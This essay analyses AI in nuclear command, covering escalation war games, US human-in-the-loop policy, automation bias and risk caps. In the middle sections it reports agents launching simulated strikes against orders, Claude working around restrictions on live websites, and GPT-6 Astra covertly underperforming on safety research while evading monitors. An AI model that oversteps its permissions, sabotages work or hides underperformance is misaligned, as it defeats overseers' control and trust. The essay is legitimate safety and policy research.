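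Models chose from a ladder of 30 actions. Eight were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. Another 11 ran from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war. The last ten involved nuclear weapons, from an announcement that their use was under consideration to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes raised a nuclear action by one to three steps, and told only the side that had chosen the action that the increase was accidental.

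In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated a lesser action it had chosen.

The models hardly ever backed down. In about 650 decisions, none of them chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. The mildest action they chose, returning to the starting positions, came up 45 times. After one side used nuclear weapons at the tactical level or above, its opponent de-escalated on the next turn in 18% of cases according to the main text, and 14% according to an appendix, but only by fighting less hard.

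### What the 95% counts

The 95% figure is a share of games, not of decisions, although Singer's essay in AI Frontiers describes the models as reaching for the nuclear trigger 95% "of the time". Payne's appendix lists 28 decisions at or above the level of a tactical strike, excluding those on the last turn of a game. Even if both sides also made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70. Such choices therefore made up between 4% and 11% of all decisions.

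Because the games are long, a model that rarely chooses nuclear use at any one decision can still do so in a large share of games. With an average of 31 decisions per game, a model that chose nuclear use 2% of the time, independently at each decision, would do so at least once in 47% of games (1 − 0.98³¹). At 10% per decision, the figure would be 96%. The rate per game matters because a single nuclear strike is a catastrophe, but it is not comparable with a rate per answer from another experiment.

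The 95% may also include a few games without a nuclear explosion, because Payne counts every step from a tactical strike upwards, and two of the higher steps are threats of an all-out attack. He notes three cases in which a model apparently made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

The rules of the game rewarded escalation too. The side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a side that gained enough won outright. A threat to destroy cities gained much less territory until one side had crossed the nuclear threshold. Payne hid the numerical values of the steps from the models, but they saw the result of every turn and could learn what worked. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the score did not count civilian deaths.

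### What a deadline changed

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at the deadline won.

GPT-5.2 played very differently under a deadline. In open-ended games, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold 17% of the time and lost every game it played against another model. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75%. In one of these, it mostly held back for 18 turns, and Gemini dismissed its nuclear warnings as a bluff. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets, but the accident rule escalated them to all-out nuclear war.

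Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's usual restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers. He thinks this training set a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute ban, but he cannot confirm this without access to OpenAI's training data and methods.

Payne's games with a deadline also used different scenarios from the games without one. Some of the deadline scenarios come close to recommending a nuclear strike. One tells the model that the side that strikes first will probably survive and that success requires "decisive nuclear action". Another tells it to consider all options because the alternative is national annihilation. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

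The best evidence for a deadline effect comes from a simulated dispute over rare-earth mines, because the description of that crisis does not mention nuclear weapons. Whoever controls more territory after turn 15 wins the entire mining concession. In one game, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that the alternative to nuclear use was certain defeat, and won after firing a tactical nuclear weapon. GPT-5.2 played only two games of this kind, too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that a safety test without time pressure could miss the behaviour that matters most in nuclear command, where time may be very short.

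### One model in three different tests

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up to Payne's work, and covers newer versions of some models and many more situations. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. The study varied the country that the model was advising and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

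About half of the scenarios concern a crisis or war. The model must choose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Together, nuclear threats and nuclear use made up from 8% of answers for the Chinese model ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model.

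*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) got almost the opposite result by asking nine models for the final move in a game. The model advises a nuclear-armed country facing an opponent that has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate, and launching guarantees victory. The instructions never mention civilians or ethics, and they say that the country's leaders expect to win. GPT-5.2 launched in 93–100% of runs, even in the version where its country was going to win anyway.

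The results for GPT-5.2 show how much depends on the design of the test:

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country for 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Make the last move when launching guarantees victory | 93–100% of runs |

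(The figures for Payne's games use his cut-off, which includes the two highest threats.)

These results are compatible. They suggest that whether GPT-5.2 chooses to use nuclear weapons depends on what the situation rewards and what the instructions leave out, so it has no single tendency that a test could measure and a nuclear command could then rely on.

Even small changes in wording can matter. Touchent asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a decision when its country was already winning, and it launched in 40% of runs in English but never in Japanese. He then kept the English prompt but told Claude which language to reason in. Telling it to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37%. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the differences are too large to be due to chance.

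GPT-5.2 and several other models launched almost every time in all four languages that Touchent tried, so switching every system to Japanese would not solve the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched less often in Japanese than in English when it was already winning, but it launched every time in French and Portuguese.

Newer models are still sensitive to framing. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a dispute between allies over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion, and an emphasis on norms strongly reduced escalation. Escalation in this game meant steps such as economic pressure or leaving the alliance, so the results provide little evidence about nuclear use.

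### Asking the same question twice

An officer who consults a model in a crisis may ask only once, but a model's answer can change from one run to the next. Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer in all five runs on 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the questions, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The Chinese model DeepSeek did so on 42%.

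Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in two runs out of five. An officer who asks once has a 40% chance of getting that recommendation and won't see that other runs gave different answers. Asking several times would reveal the disagreement, but it would take time and would not show which answer was right. A consistent model is also not necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on these questions, yet it chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

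The models also gave different advice to different countries in identical situations. On average, they chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. A quarter of the sampled answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But a model might also use such assumptions about countries when interpreting an adversary's behaviour. An American analyst who asked what North Korea would do next could get a more alarming answer than the evidence justified.

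### Agents without permission

*Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 14,400 simulations with 12 models to study whether agents would take catastrophic actions, such as a nuclear strike, without permission. The agent's superior denied every request for permission. Most models still took a catastrophic action, at rates ranging from 13% to 99% of runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to do so in the war scenarios.

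*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that better reasoning did not solve the problem and that some agents launched simulated nuclear strikes against a superior's orders. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may obey more reliably. But the experiment shows why a written instruction to wait for a human is weaker than a lock. The codes and two-person rule that protect real nuclear weapons would stop an agent that ignored its instructions, unless somebody had given it the means to launch. An agent with permission to change communication links or alert messages would face fewer physical barriers.

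### Earlier games and the comparison with people

Such research began with weaker models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), five models played games in which eight countries interacted over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. Every model escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive model was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits Payne's suspicion that this training encourages restraint.

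Simple changes can make such a model escalate much less. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. Reducing the randomness of its output almost to zero lowered the average escalation score by 48%. An instruction of fewer than 50 words, which asked the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting, lowered the score by 57% and reduced the number of nuclear actions from about six in ten simulations to none.

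Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results are encouraging for a command that writes its own instructions and tests them carefully. But if 50 words of instructions can more than halve escalation, different instructions might increase it just as much, as Touchent's instruction to think in English did. A command would also have to make sure that its cautious instructions still worked after each model update.

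None of these experiments shows that AI is more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. The New York Post made that claim in a headline about Payne's study, but no people played his game. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. They explain that a fair comparison would need many experts because experts disagree so much, and they recommend collecting human answers in future.

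*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the main comparison of models with human experts, using a war game between the United States and China. Models and people made similar choices on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest they differed systematically, and the models could be more aggressive. Their aggressiveness depended partly on whether they first simulated a discussion among the players or directly stated what the players would do. The game did not include nuclear weapons, so it does not provide the human comparison that Payne's results lack.

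Human players would be an imperfect standard anyway. Pranay Vaddi told ChinaTalk that some people like to pretend to use nuclear weapons, and that the frequency of nuclear use depends on what a game is for. If the organisers want to study how to restore peace after a nuclear strike, the game has to include one.

### Which results matter for decision support

Singer's objection that these studies give AI a role no government would give it applies most strongly to the launch decisions. Payne himself writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Forced choices make the games even less realistic. Jensen and colleagues reran some questions with "none of the above" added, and models chose it in 19% of answers to the escalation questions. The models often proposed combining the listed options or attached conditions to one, as a human adviser might.

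A more plausible job for a model is to forecast what an adversary will do, and Payne's games also provide evidence on this. He counted a forecast as accurate if it fell within 50 points of the opponent's actual move on a scale that runs up to 1,000. By this standard, Claude was accurate 66% of the time, GPT-5.2 59% and Gemini 51%. But the standard is lenient. On the lower part of the scale, 50 points separate border incursions from all-out conventional war, so a forecast that confused the two could count as accurate.

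Depending on the model, between 6% and 11% of forecasts underestimated the opponent's move by at least 200 points. The models did worst when a deadline led an opponent to change its behaviour suddenly after many turns of restraint. Human analysts make this mistake too, and a rival planning a surprise attack would try to encourage it. The opponents were other AI models, though, so these results are only indirect evidence of how well a model would predict a human leader.

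*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* says that no method exists for verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Simulations can prove that a model sometimes behaves dangerously but not that it never will, because the next scenario may contain a deadline, a reward or a phrase that nobody tested.

### Unintended actions on real websites

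Games also don't show whether a model would behave the same way if its actions had real effects. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents that did have real effects, in which Claude took unintended actions on live websites, including US government sites. Usually Claude had met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped.

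In July, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

Anthropic replied that the overall impact was minimal, but it cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The incidents make the earlier example of the agent that rerouted nuclear messages more plausible, because that agent also worked around a restriction to complete its task. They do not show that Claude would interfere with nuclear systems.

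Anthropic's remedy has a drawback that would be more serious for a nuclear command. Testing an agent on an isolated copy of a network protects the real one, but the copy may lack the faults, traffic and confused operators that the agent would meet in a crisis. Testing on the live network would be more realistic, but a mistake could block or alter a real message. The two-month delay is also worrying, because an error in a warning assessment could do damage within minutes.

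### Poor work that nobody noticed

An agent can also do its job badly on purpose, or at least appear to. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) describes such a case. OpenAI staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or made up obstacles when helping with AI safety research. They then gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items in the capability version and about 10% in the safety version, and it did not disclose that it was doing worse work.

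An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no difference. The gap grew while OpenAI was training GPT-6 Astra with reinforcement learning, but the company could not identify the exact cause. GPT-6 Astra did worse on tasks it had ethical doubts about. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been the right response to many of these tasks, such as teaching a model to evade monitoring. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly failed to detect the problem.

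Work on nuclear targeting could easily raise similar doubts. Officers could give a strike plan to someone else if a model openly refused to draft it, but if the model quietly produced a bad plan, they might not find out until a president needed it. It is not known whether any model would do this in nuclear work, and OpenAI's result came from coding tasks.

Testing for such behaviour takes a lot of data. A tester would need roughly 490 graded items of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 16% to 10% at the usual standard of statistical significance, assuming independent results. OpenAI could create matched tasks because it only had to change their stated purpose. A nuclear command cannot collect hundreds of results from real missile warnings. It could instead compare an agent's work in exercises labelled "real" with its work in exercises labelled "practice", but the agent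 might recognise both as exercises.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has argued that the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR examined this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

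METR described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If a model is considered safe because its capabilities are limited, that assurance weakens with every more capable model, so it is a poor basis for a nuclear system that will stay in service for years. A nuclear command could partly compensate by giving its agent few permissions, which would limit the harm the agent could do however capable it became. But the command would need its own evidence that those limits worked, because a developer's assessment of a model in general use does not cover the command's particular networks, tools and instructions.

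## Whether a human in the loop is enough

Limiting an agent's permissions can stop it from sending an order, but an officer may still believe its mistakes. Governments mostly address this danger by promising that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The value of this promise depends on exactly what it covers and how well people check a machine's output.

### What the United States has promised

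*The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) quotes a senior defence official as saying in February 2026 that it was still Pentagon policy to have "a human in the loop on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". The hypothetical attack was a missile flying towards the United States, and Pentagon officials wanted to know whether they could use Anthropic's Claude model to help shoot it down. Anthropic says it has agreed to missile defence uses. The policy covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a commercial model could help officers respond to a nuclear attack without breaching it.

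In Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, the annual law that sets military policy, Congress stated that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" (text from *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). Read literally, that principle protects the steps that follow a president's decision. It would stop AI from replacing the launch crew, but not from writing the warning that persuaded the president to give the order. In the same section, Congress welcomes AI as a way to make early warning networks more secure.

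Other American statements are broader. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. The Trump administration used similar words in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Warning analysis surely helps to inform the president, so this broader wording should cover it. But the Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" concerns weapons that need an operator to select and authorise each target, so it leaves unclear whether an officer who reads out an AI-written assessment counts as the human in the loop.

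The rules behind the promise have also become less clear. In 2024 the Biden administration prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions that inform or carry out a decision to use nuclear weapons. Arms Control Today's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* reports that the ban allowed no waivers. President Trump rescinded the underlying memorandum "and associated guidance" in June 2026, apparently including this ban. The public text of the replacement memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), does not mention nuclear weapons, though Trump also ordered a classified annex. The public text requires AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. That definition suits a logistics tool better than a missile-warning system, because nobody can undo a launch.

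Congress may soon go further. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The AI provisions of the fiscal 2026 act that *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) discusses do not concern nuclear launch. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. In late November, negotiators from both chambers were still working on the final act, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

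Even the Senate's ban would not cover the assessments that lead to a decision. In the February Philadelphia Inquirer article, reprinted from The Washington Post, Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative says the question is how much AI will affect the human decision. Shaw and colleagues interviewed 32 experts for a study prompted by the same concern. A human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient if AI makes the information humans rely on less reliable.

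### Four false alarms

In the past false alarms that people often cite as proof that humans catch machines' mistakes, humans caught each mistake by using something that the faulty machine had not supplied.

On 5 October 1960 a new American radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive missile attack. Its signals had bounced off the rising Moon. Officers at NORAD had no warning satellites, but they knew that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, which made a Soviet attack unlikely.

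On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a large Soviet attack because data from a training scenario, designed to look realistic, had entered the live warning system. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and dismissed the alarm within minutes.

On 3 June 1980, and again three days later, a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar put false numbers of missiles on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers changed without any pattern, screens at different headquarters showed different numbers, and the sensors had detected no missiles.

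On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported five American missiles because sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered its sensors. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites the case as an example of the danger of relying on immature or poorly tested systems. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that he distrusted the new system and that a real American attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. He could not be sure until ground radars had had time to detect any missiles and found none.

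People recognized the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by checking an independent source, while in 1960 and 1983 they relied more on their knowledge of the context. These cases are a biased sample, though, because an error that nobody caught might have started a war that left no historians to study it.

### When one system supplies the whole picture

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for AI that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence to find connections analysts might miss. It also describes software from the defence company Northrop Grumman that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. Software like this might have recognised the Moon in 1960. Other AI could look for odd readings from a broken component, like those in 1980.

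Suppose that one AI system merges all the data and every headquarters displays its conclusion. Officers facing the 1979 alarm could still call the radar sites, but this would help only if the crews there checked their own raw data instead of the shared display. Every screen would show the same error, so the disagreement between screens that exposed the 1980 fault would disappear. A language model might also plausibly explain the jumping numbers as a small first launch followed by a larger wave.

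Officers would still know about politics and strategy, but the AI could interpret these too. Petrov thought that an attack with five missiles made no sense. An AI might have produced a plausible but wrong argument that the five missiles could be an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership before the main attack. Agahi warns that AI may lack the political context needed to judge whether a launch is a real threat, but a language model without that context could still write a fluent assessment.

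More time would not help much either if officers spent it rereading the same summary.

In a September 2025 article for the Arms Control Association, Jack Shanahan argued that the growing agreement that humans must make launch decisions overshadows the risk that AI will give leaders false confidence in their information, which he considers a harder problem. He expects people to trust machines too much when time is short, the evidence is ambiguous and stress is extreme. Unnoticed errors could then reinforce one another. For instance, an officer might approve a mistaken report, and the next officer might count that approval as further evidence.

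Shanahan writes that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. This is an experienced official's judgement, not a measurement, so it is worth comparing with experiments on how people use automated advice.

### How often people accept a machine's mistakes

Automation bias can make people overlook a problem because the machine raised no alert. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of the important events, while those whose aid failed to flag the same events responded correctly to only 59%. In a warning centre, officers could similarly miss a real missile because the software had filtered it out.

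People also act on false alarms that other evidence contradicts. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) showed airline pilots in a simulator a false engine-fire message that their other instruments did not support. Every pilot who received the message shut down the engine. About two-thirds later remembered at least one confirming sign that had never appeared. False memories like these would be dangerous on a warning conference call, where an officer could unknowingly report one as independent confirmation of a faulty message.

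Experience helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but not reliably enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least and most experienced groups both classified about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group got 20% right and the most experienced got 46%.

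Training people to use AI does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of such training. The doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from a language model. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73%, against 85% for the others. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 23 percentage points.

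A little knowledge of AI may even be worse than none. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received advice from an AI and others from a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI trusted it slightly too little. Those with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

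Horowitz and Kahn compared different people and did not train anyone, so their results do not prove that a short course would make a cautious officer careless. But the results complicate Singer's proposal to teach leaders what AI can and cannot do, and they matter for the AI curriculum that the White House ordered for national security staff in June 2026.

None of these experiments involved nuclear warning officers, who work in teams, follow scripts and practise often. That may make them better at catching errors than a doctor working alone. But the doctors and pilots were doing familiar work, whereas no warning officer has ever seen a real nuclear attack.

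An AI can also be persuasive even when it is wrong. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is a good reason not to treat an AI's convincing explanation as evidence that a warning is correct. It does not show that an AI could talk a commander into a nuclear strike, since asking for money is very different from assessing a missile warning, and a commander can consult sensors and colleagues.

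### Rejecting a correct warning

A command that taught its officers to distrust every machine would risk the opposite error. On 7 December 1941, two American radar operators in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft about 50 minutes before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The officer who took their call knew that American bombers were due from the mainland, and he told them not to worry. He dismissed a real attack because he knew the context, which is the same kind of knowledge that helped people recognize the false alarms of 1960 and 1983.

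Experts can also give good automated advice too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023) found that information about a patient's background improved radiologists' work, but AI predictions did not always make them more accurate, partly because the radiologists relied too heavily on their own readings. They also failed to allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. When a doctor and an AI agree about the same X-ray, their agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate tests would provide, and the same is true of an officer and an AI looking at the same satellite data.

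How safely a country can doubt a warning of nuclear attack depends on whether its own weapons would survive one. If American officers reject a real warning, the president loses the chance to fire before the warheads land, but submarines can still retaliate. Accepting a false warning might lead the president to start a nuclear war, so the United States has good reason to err on the side of doubt. Doubt is riskier for a country whose weapons might not survive an attack, and Su and colleagues warn that the fear of missing an attack could push states to adopt AI faster and more widely.

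### What makes a human check real

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) mainly argues that states must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. To do that, they need a way to tell whether human involvement is a real check or only a formality.

An officer's confirmation of a warning multiplies the odds of a real attack by *a*/*b*, where *a* is the chance that the officer confirms a correct warning and *b* is the chance that the officer confirms a false one. If the estimated chance of an attack is 1% and the officer confirms 95% of correct warnings and 90% of false ones, confirmation barely changes the estimate. If the officer instead confirms only 5% of false warnings, confirmation raises the estimate to about 16%, and a refusal to confirm lowers it to about 0.05%. An officer who rejected every warning would never confirm a false one, but would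 leave the country with no warning of a real attack.

If an AI's false conclusions look just like its correct ones, an officer who sees only the conclusions is as likely to approve a false one as a correct one, however skilled or careful the officer is. To catch the AI's errors, the officer needs independent information, such as a raw satellite image or a call to a radar crew that has not seen the AI's output.

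Officers also need time to get this information and think about it. If calling the radar site takes four minutes and they have only two, they can only guess. A safeguard should not depend on the officer on duty guessing correctly, as Petrov did.

Competence means being able to read the raw data and knowing how the AI tends to fail. Officers may lose their skill at reading the data if software does it for them every day. Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft would make the Pentagon study how AI affects its forces' skills. Officers also need test results to know how a tool fails. The fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year. A warning tool that only a few dozen officers use might not qualify.

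Finally, an officer who finds an error needs the authority to refuse. At a minimum, officers must be able to withhold confirmation and make sure the president hears about the error, and no procedure should treat their silence as agreement. They also need to know that expressing doubt will not ruin their careers. Petrov said his superiors reprimanded him for not filling in his logbook during the alarm.

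These conditions are hardest to meet for the president, the person at the centre of every pledge. A president has complete authority to refuse, but relies on information that others have prepared, has less than 10 minutes to decide and may never have practised. The president could fully satisfy the Pentagon's promise and still have no way to catch a false warning. The officers who assess the data and speak on the conference calls therefore have to do most of the checking earlier.

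A command could test whether those officers provide a real check by planting errors in exercises and counting how many they catch. The exercises should also include correct warnings, to count how many the officers wrongly reject, and should run at the speed of a real crisis. The exercise data would have to stay on a separate system, since the false alarm of 1979 happened when such data entered the live warning system.

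## Whether the risk can be measured and capped

A government could estimate its risk of an accidental nuclear launch from several numbers, including the share of planted errors that officers miss. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want governments to make such estimates and agree to keep the risk below a limit, such as 1 in 10,000,000 a year. They wrote three weeks after the American and Chinese leaders met in Peru in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

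Saltini and Pan think such pledges create a false sense of security, because an accident can become more likely even while a person remains in the loop. They would add to the pledges a general goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, and a numerical limit to make that goal measurable.

The goal and the limit can conflict. Suppose a country's present risk is 1 in 1,000 a year and AI would cut it to 1 in 100,000. That would easily meet the goal, but the risk would still be 100 times the limit. In another country, where the risk is 1 in a billion, AI could make an accident 50 times more likely without breaching the limit. Governments would have to decide which standard comes first, because a strict limit could block AI that makes an old, error-prone system safer.

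### Rules that set a result

The proposal borrows from the regulation of civil nuclear power, where some rules are performance-based: they set a required result and let the operator choose how to achieve it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the example of a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or uses an automatic device. A rule that requires a human in the loop is more like one that requires the skydiver to pull a cord, because it prescribes the method.

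Technology-neutral rules apply the same standard to very different designs. New types of reactor have made many older safety requirements irrelevant because those requirements assumed a traditional design. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* describes one response, an optional American licensing process that took effect in April 2026 and covers a wider range of reactor technologies. Saltini and Pan want a similar approach to nuclear command, with a limit that applies whether a country relies on floppy disks or on the most advanced AI. That limit would not become obsolete when something else replaces today's language models.

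### The precedent in reactor safety

American regulators originally required several layers of protection against the reactor accidents they could foresee, without calculating how likely those accidents were. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 changed this by using probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely an accident is by mapping chains of failures and multiplying their probabilities. Its tools include event trees, which start with a single fault and branch wherever a safeguard could work or fail, and fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes.

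The reactor safety study took three years and cost $3 million, but its team had little data, and no reactor had yet had the kind of meltdown they were studying. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, by the agency's historian, recounts that the executive summary still presented very low accident probabilities with great confidence. A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the NRC then withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Experts disagreed about whether the study's risk estimates were too high or too low. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compares the committee's findings with those of a power industry institute, argues that they were probably too high.

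Two months after the NRC withdrew its endorsement, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator mistakes, which the study had identified as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown. The study had been useful for understanding how an accident could happen, even though its estimates of how often one would happen were doubtful, and regulators gradually returned to the method.

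Saltini and Pan cite a benchmark, published by the NRC in 1986, under which a reactor should have less than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per year of an accident that releases a large amount of radioactive material. But the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* shows that this is a weaker precedent than it sounds. The commissioners only proposed the benchmark for their staff to study, and did not define a "large release". In 1990 they decided that the calculations were too uncertain for such numbers to serve as licensing requirements. In 1993 the staff concluded that, under any definition of a large release, the benchmark would be far stricter than the public health goals it was meant to support, and the commissioners let them stop working on it.

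Regulators instead relied on two simpler figures. Severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and if it does, the chance that the containment fails should be no more than 1 in 10. Because the figures are separate, good protection of the core can't make up for a weak containment. For existing plants, regulators use the figures mainly to judge whether a new safety requirement is worthwhile, not to decide whether a plant may operate.

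A limit on accidental launches would also need a definition of "accidental". Saltini and Pan's example involves strike recommendations based on false data, so they apparently include a launch that a leader orders by mistake. It is less clear whether a launch would count if weeks of misleading AI summaries had convinced a president that war was inevitable.

### A worked example

Saltini and Pan outline an event tree that begins when an AI system hallucinates evidence of a threat. They give no figures, so the ones below are invented.

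Suppose an AI warning system produces a false report of an attack once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. Other sensors fail to correct 1 in 100 of these reports. Operators fail to catch 5% of those that remain, and leaders act on 1 in 100 of those that reach them. The expected number of accidental launches per year is then:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0000005

The risk is 5 in 10,000,000, or five times the limit. The command could reduce it to the limit by training operators until they missed only 1% of false reports, or by improving the AI until it produced a false report only once in 50 years. A performance-based rule would allow either.

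The command would have to do much better than this, because the limit covers every possible cause of an accidental launch. The NRC's safety advisers supported a rule of thumb that no single issue or type of accident should account for more than about 10% of a numerical goal. That would leave 1 in 100,000,000 for this chain of events, and the risk in the example is 50 times that.

### When safeguards fail together

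Each figure after the first must be the chance that a safeguard fails when the earlier ones have already failed. The operators' usual error rate is the right figure only if their mistakes are independent of the other failures. Suppose the AI that produced a false report also prepares the screen that operators use to check it. If the screen shows a convincing explanation of the supposed attack and operators miss half of the false reports, the risk rises tenfold, even though the command still has the same number of safeguards and a human in the loop.

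This is a common-cause failure, because the AI's error now weakens the human check as well. The table adds a case in which the AI also merges the data from the other sensors, so those sensors correct only half of its false reports.

| Case | Sensors miss | Operators miss | Launches per 10,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| Operators rely on the AI's picture | 1% | 50% | 50 |
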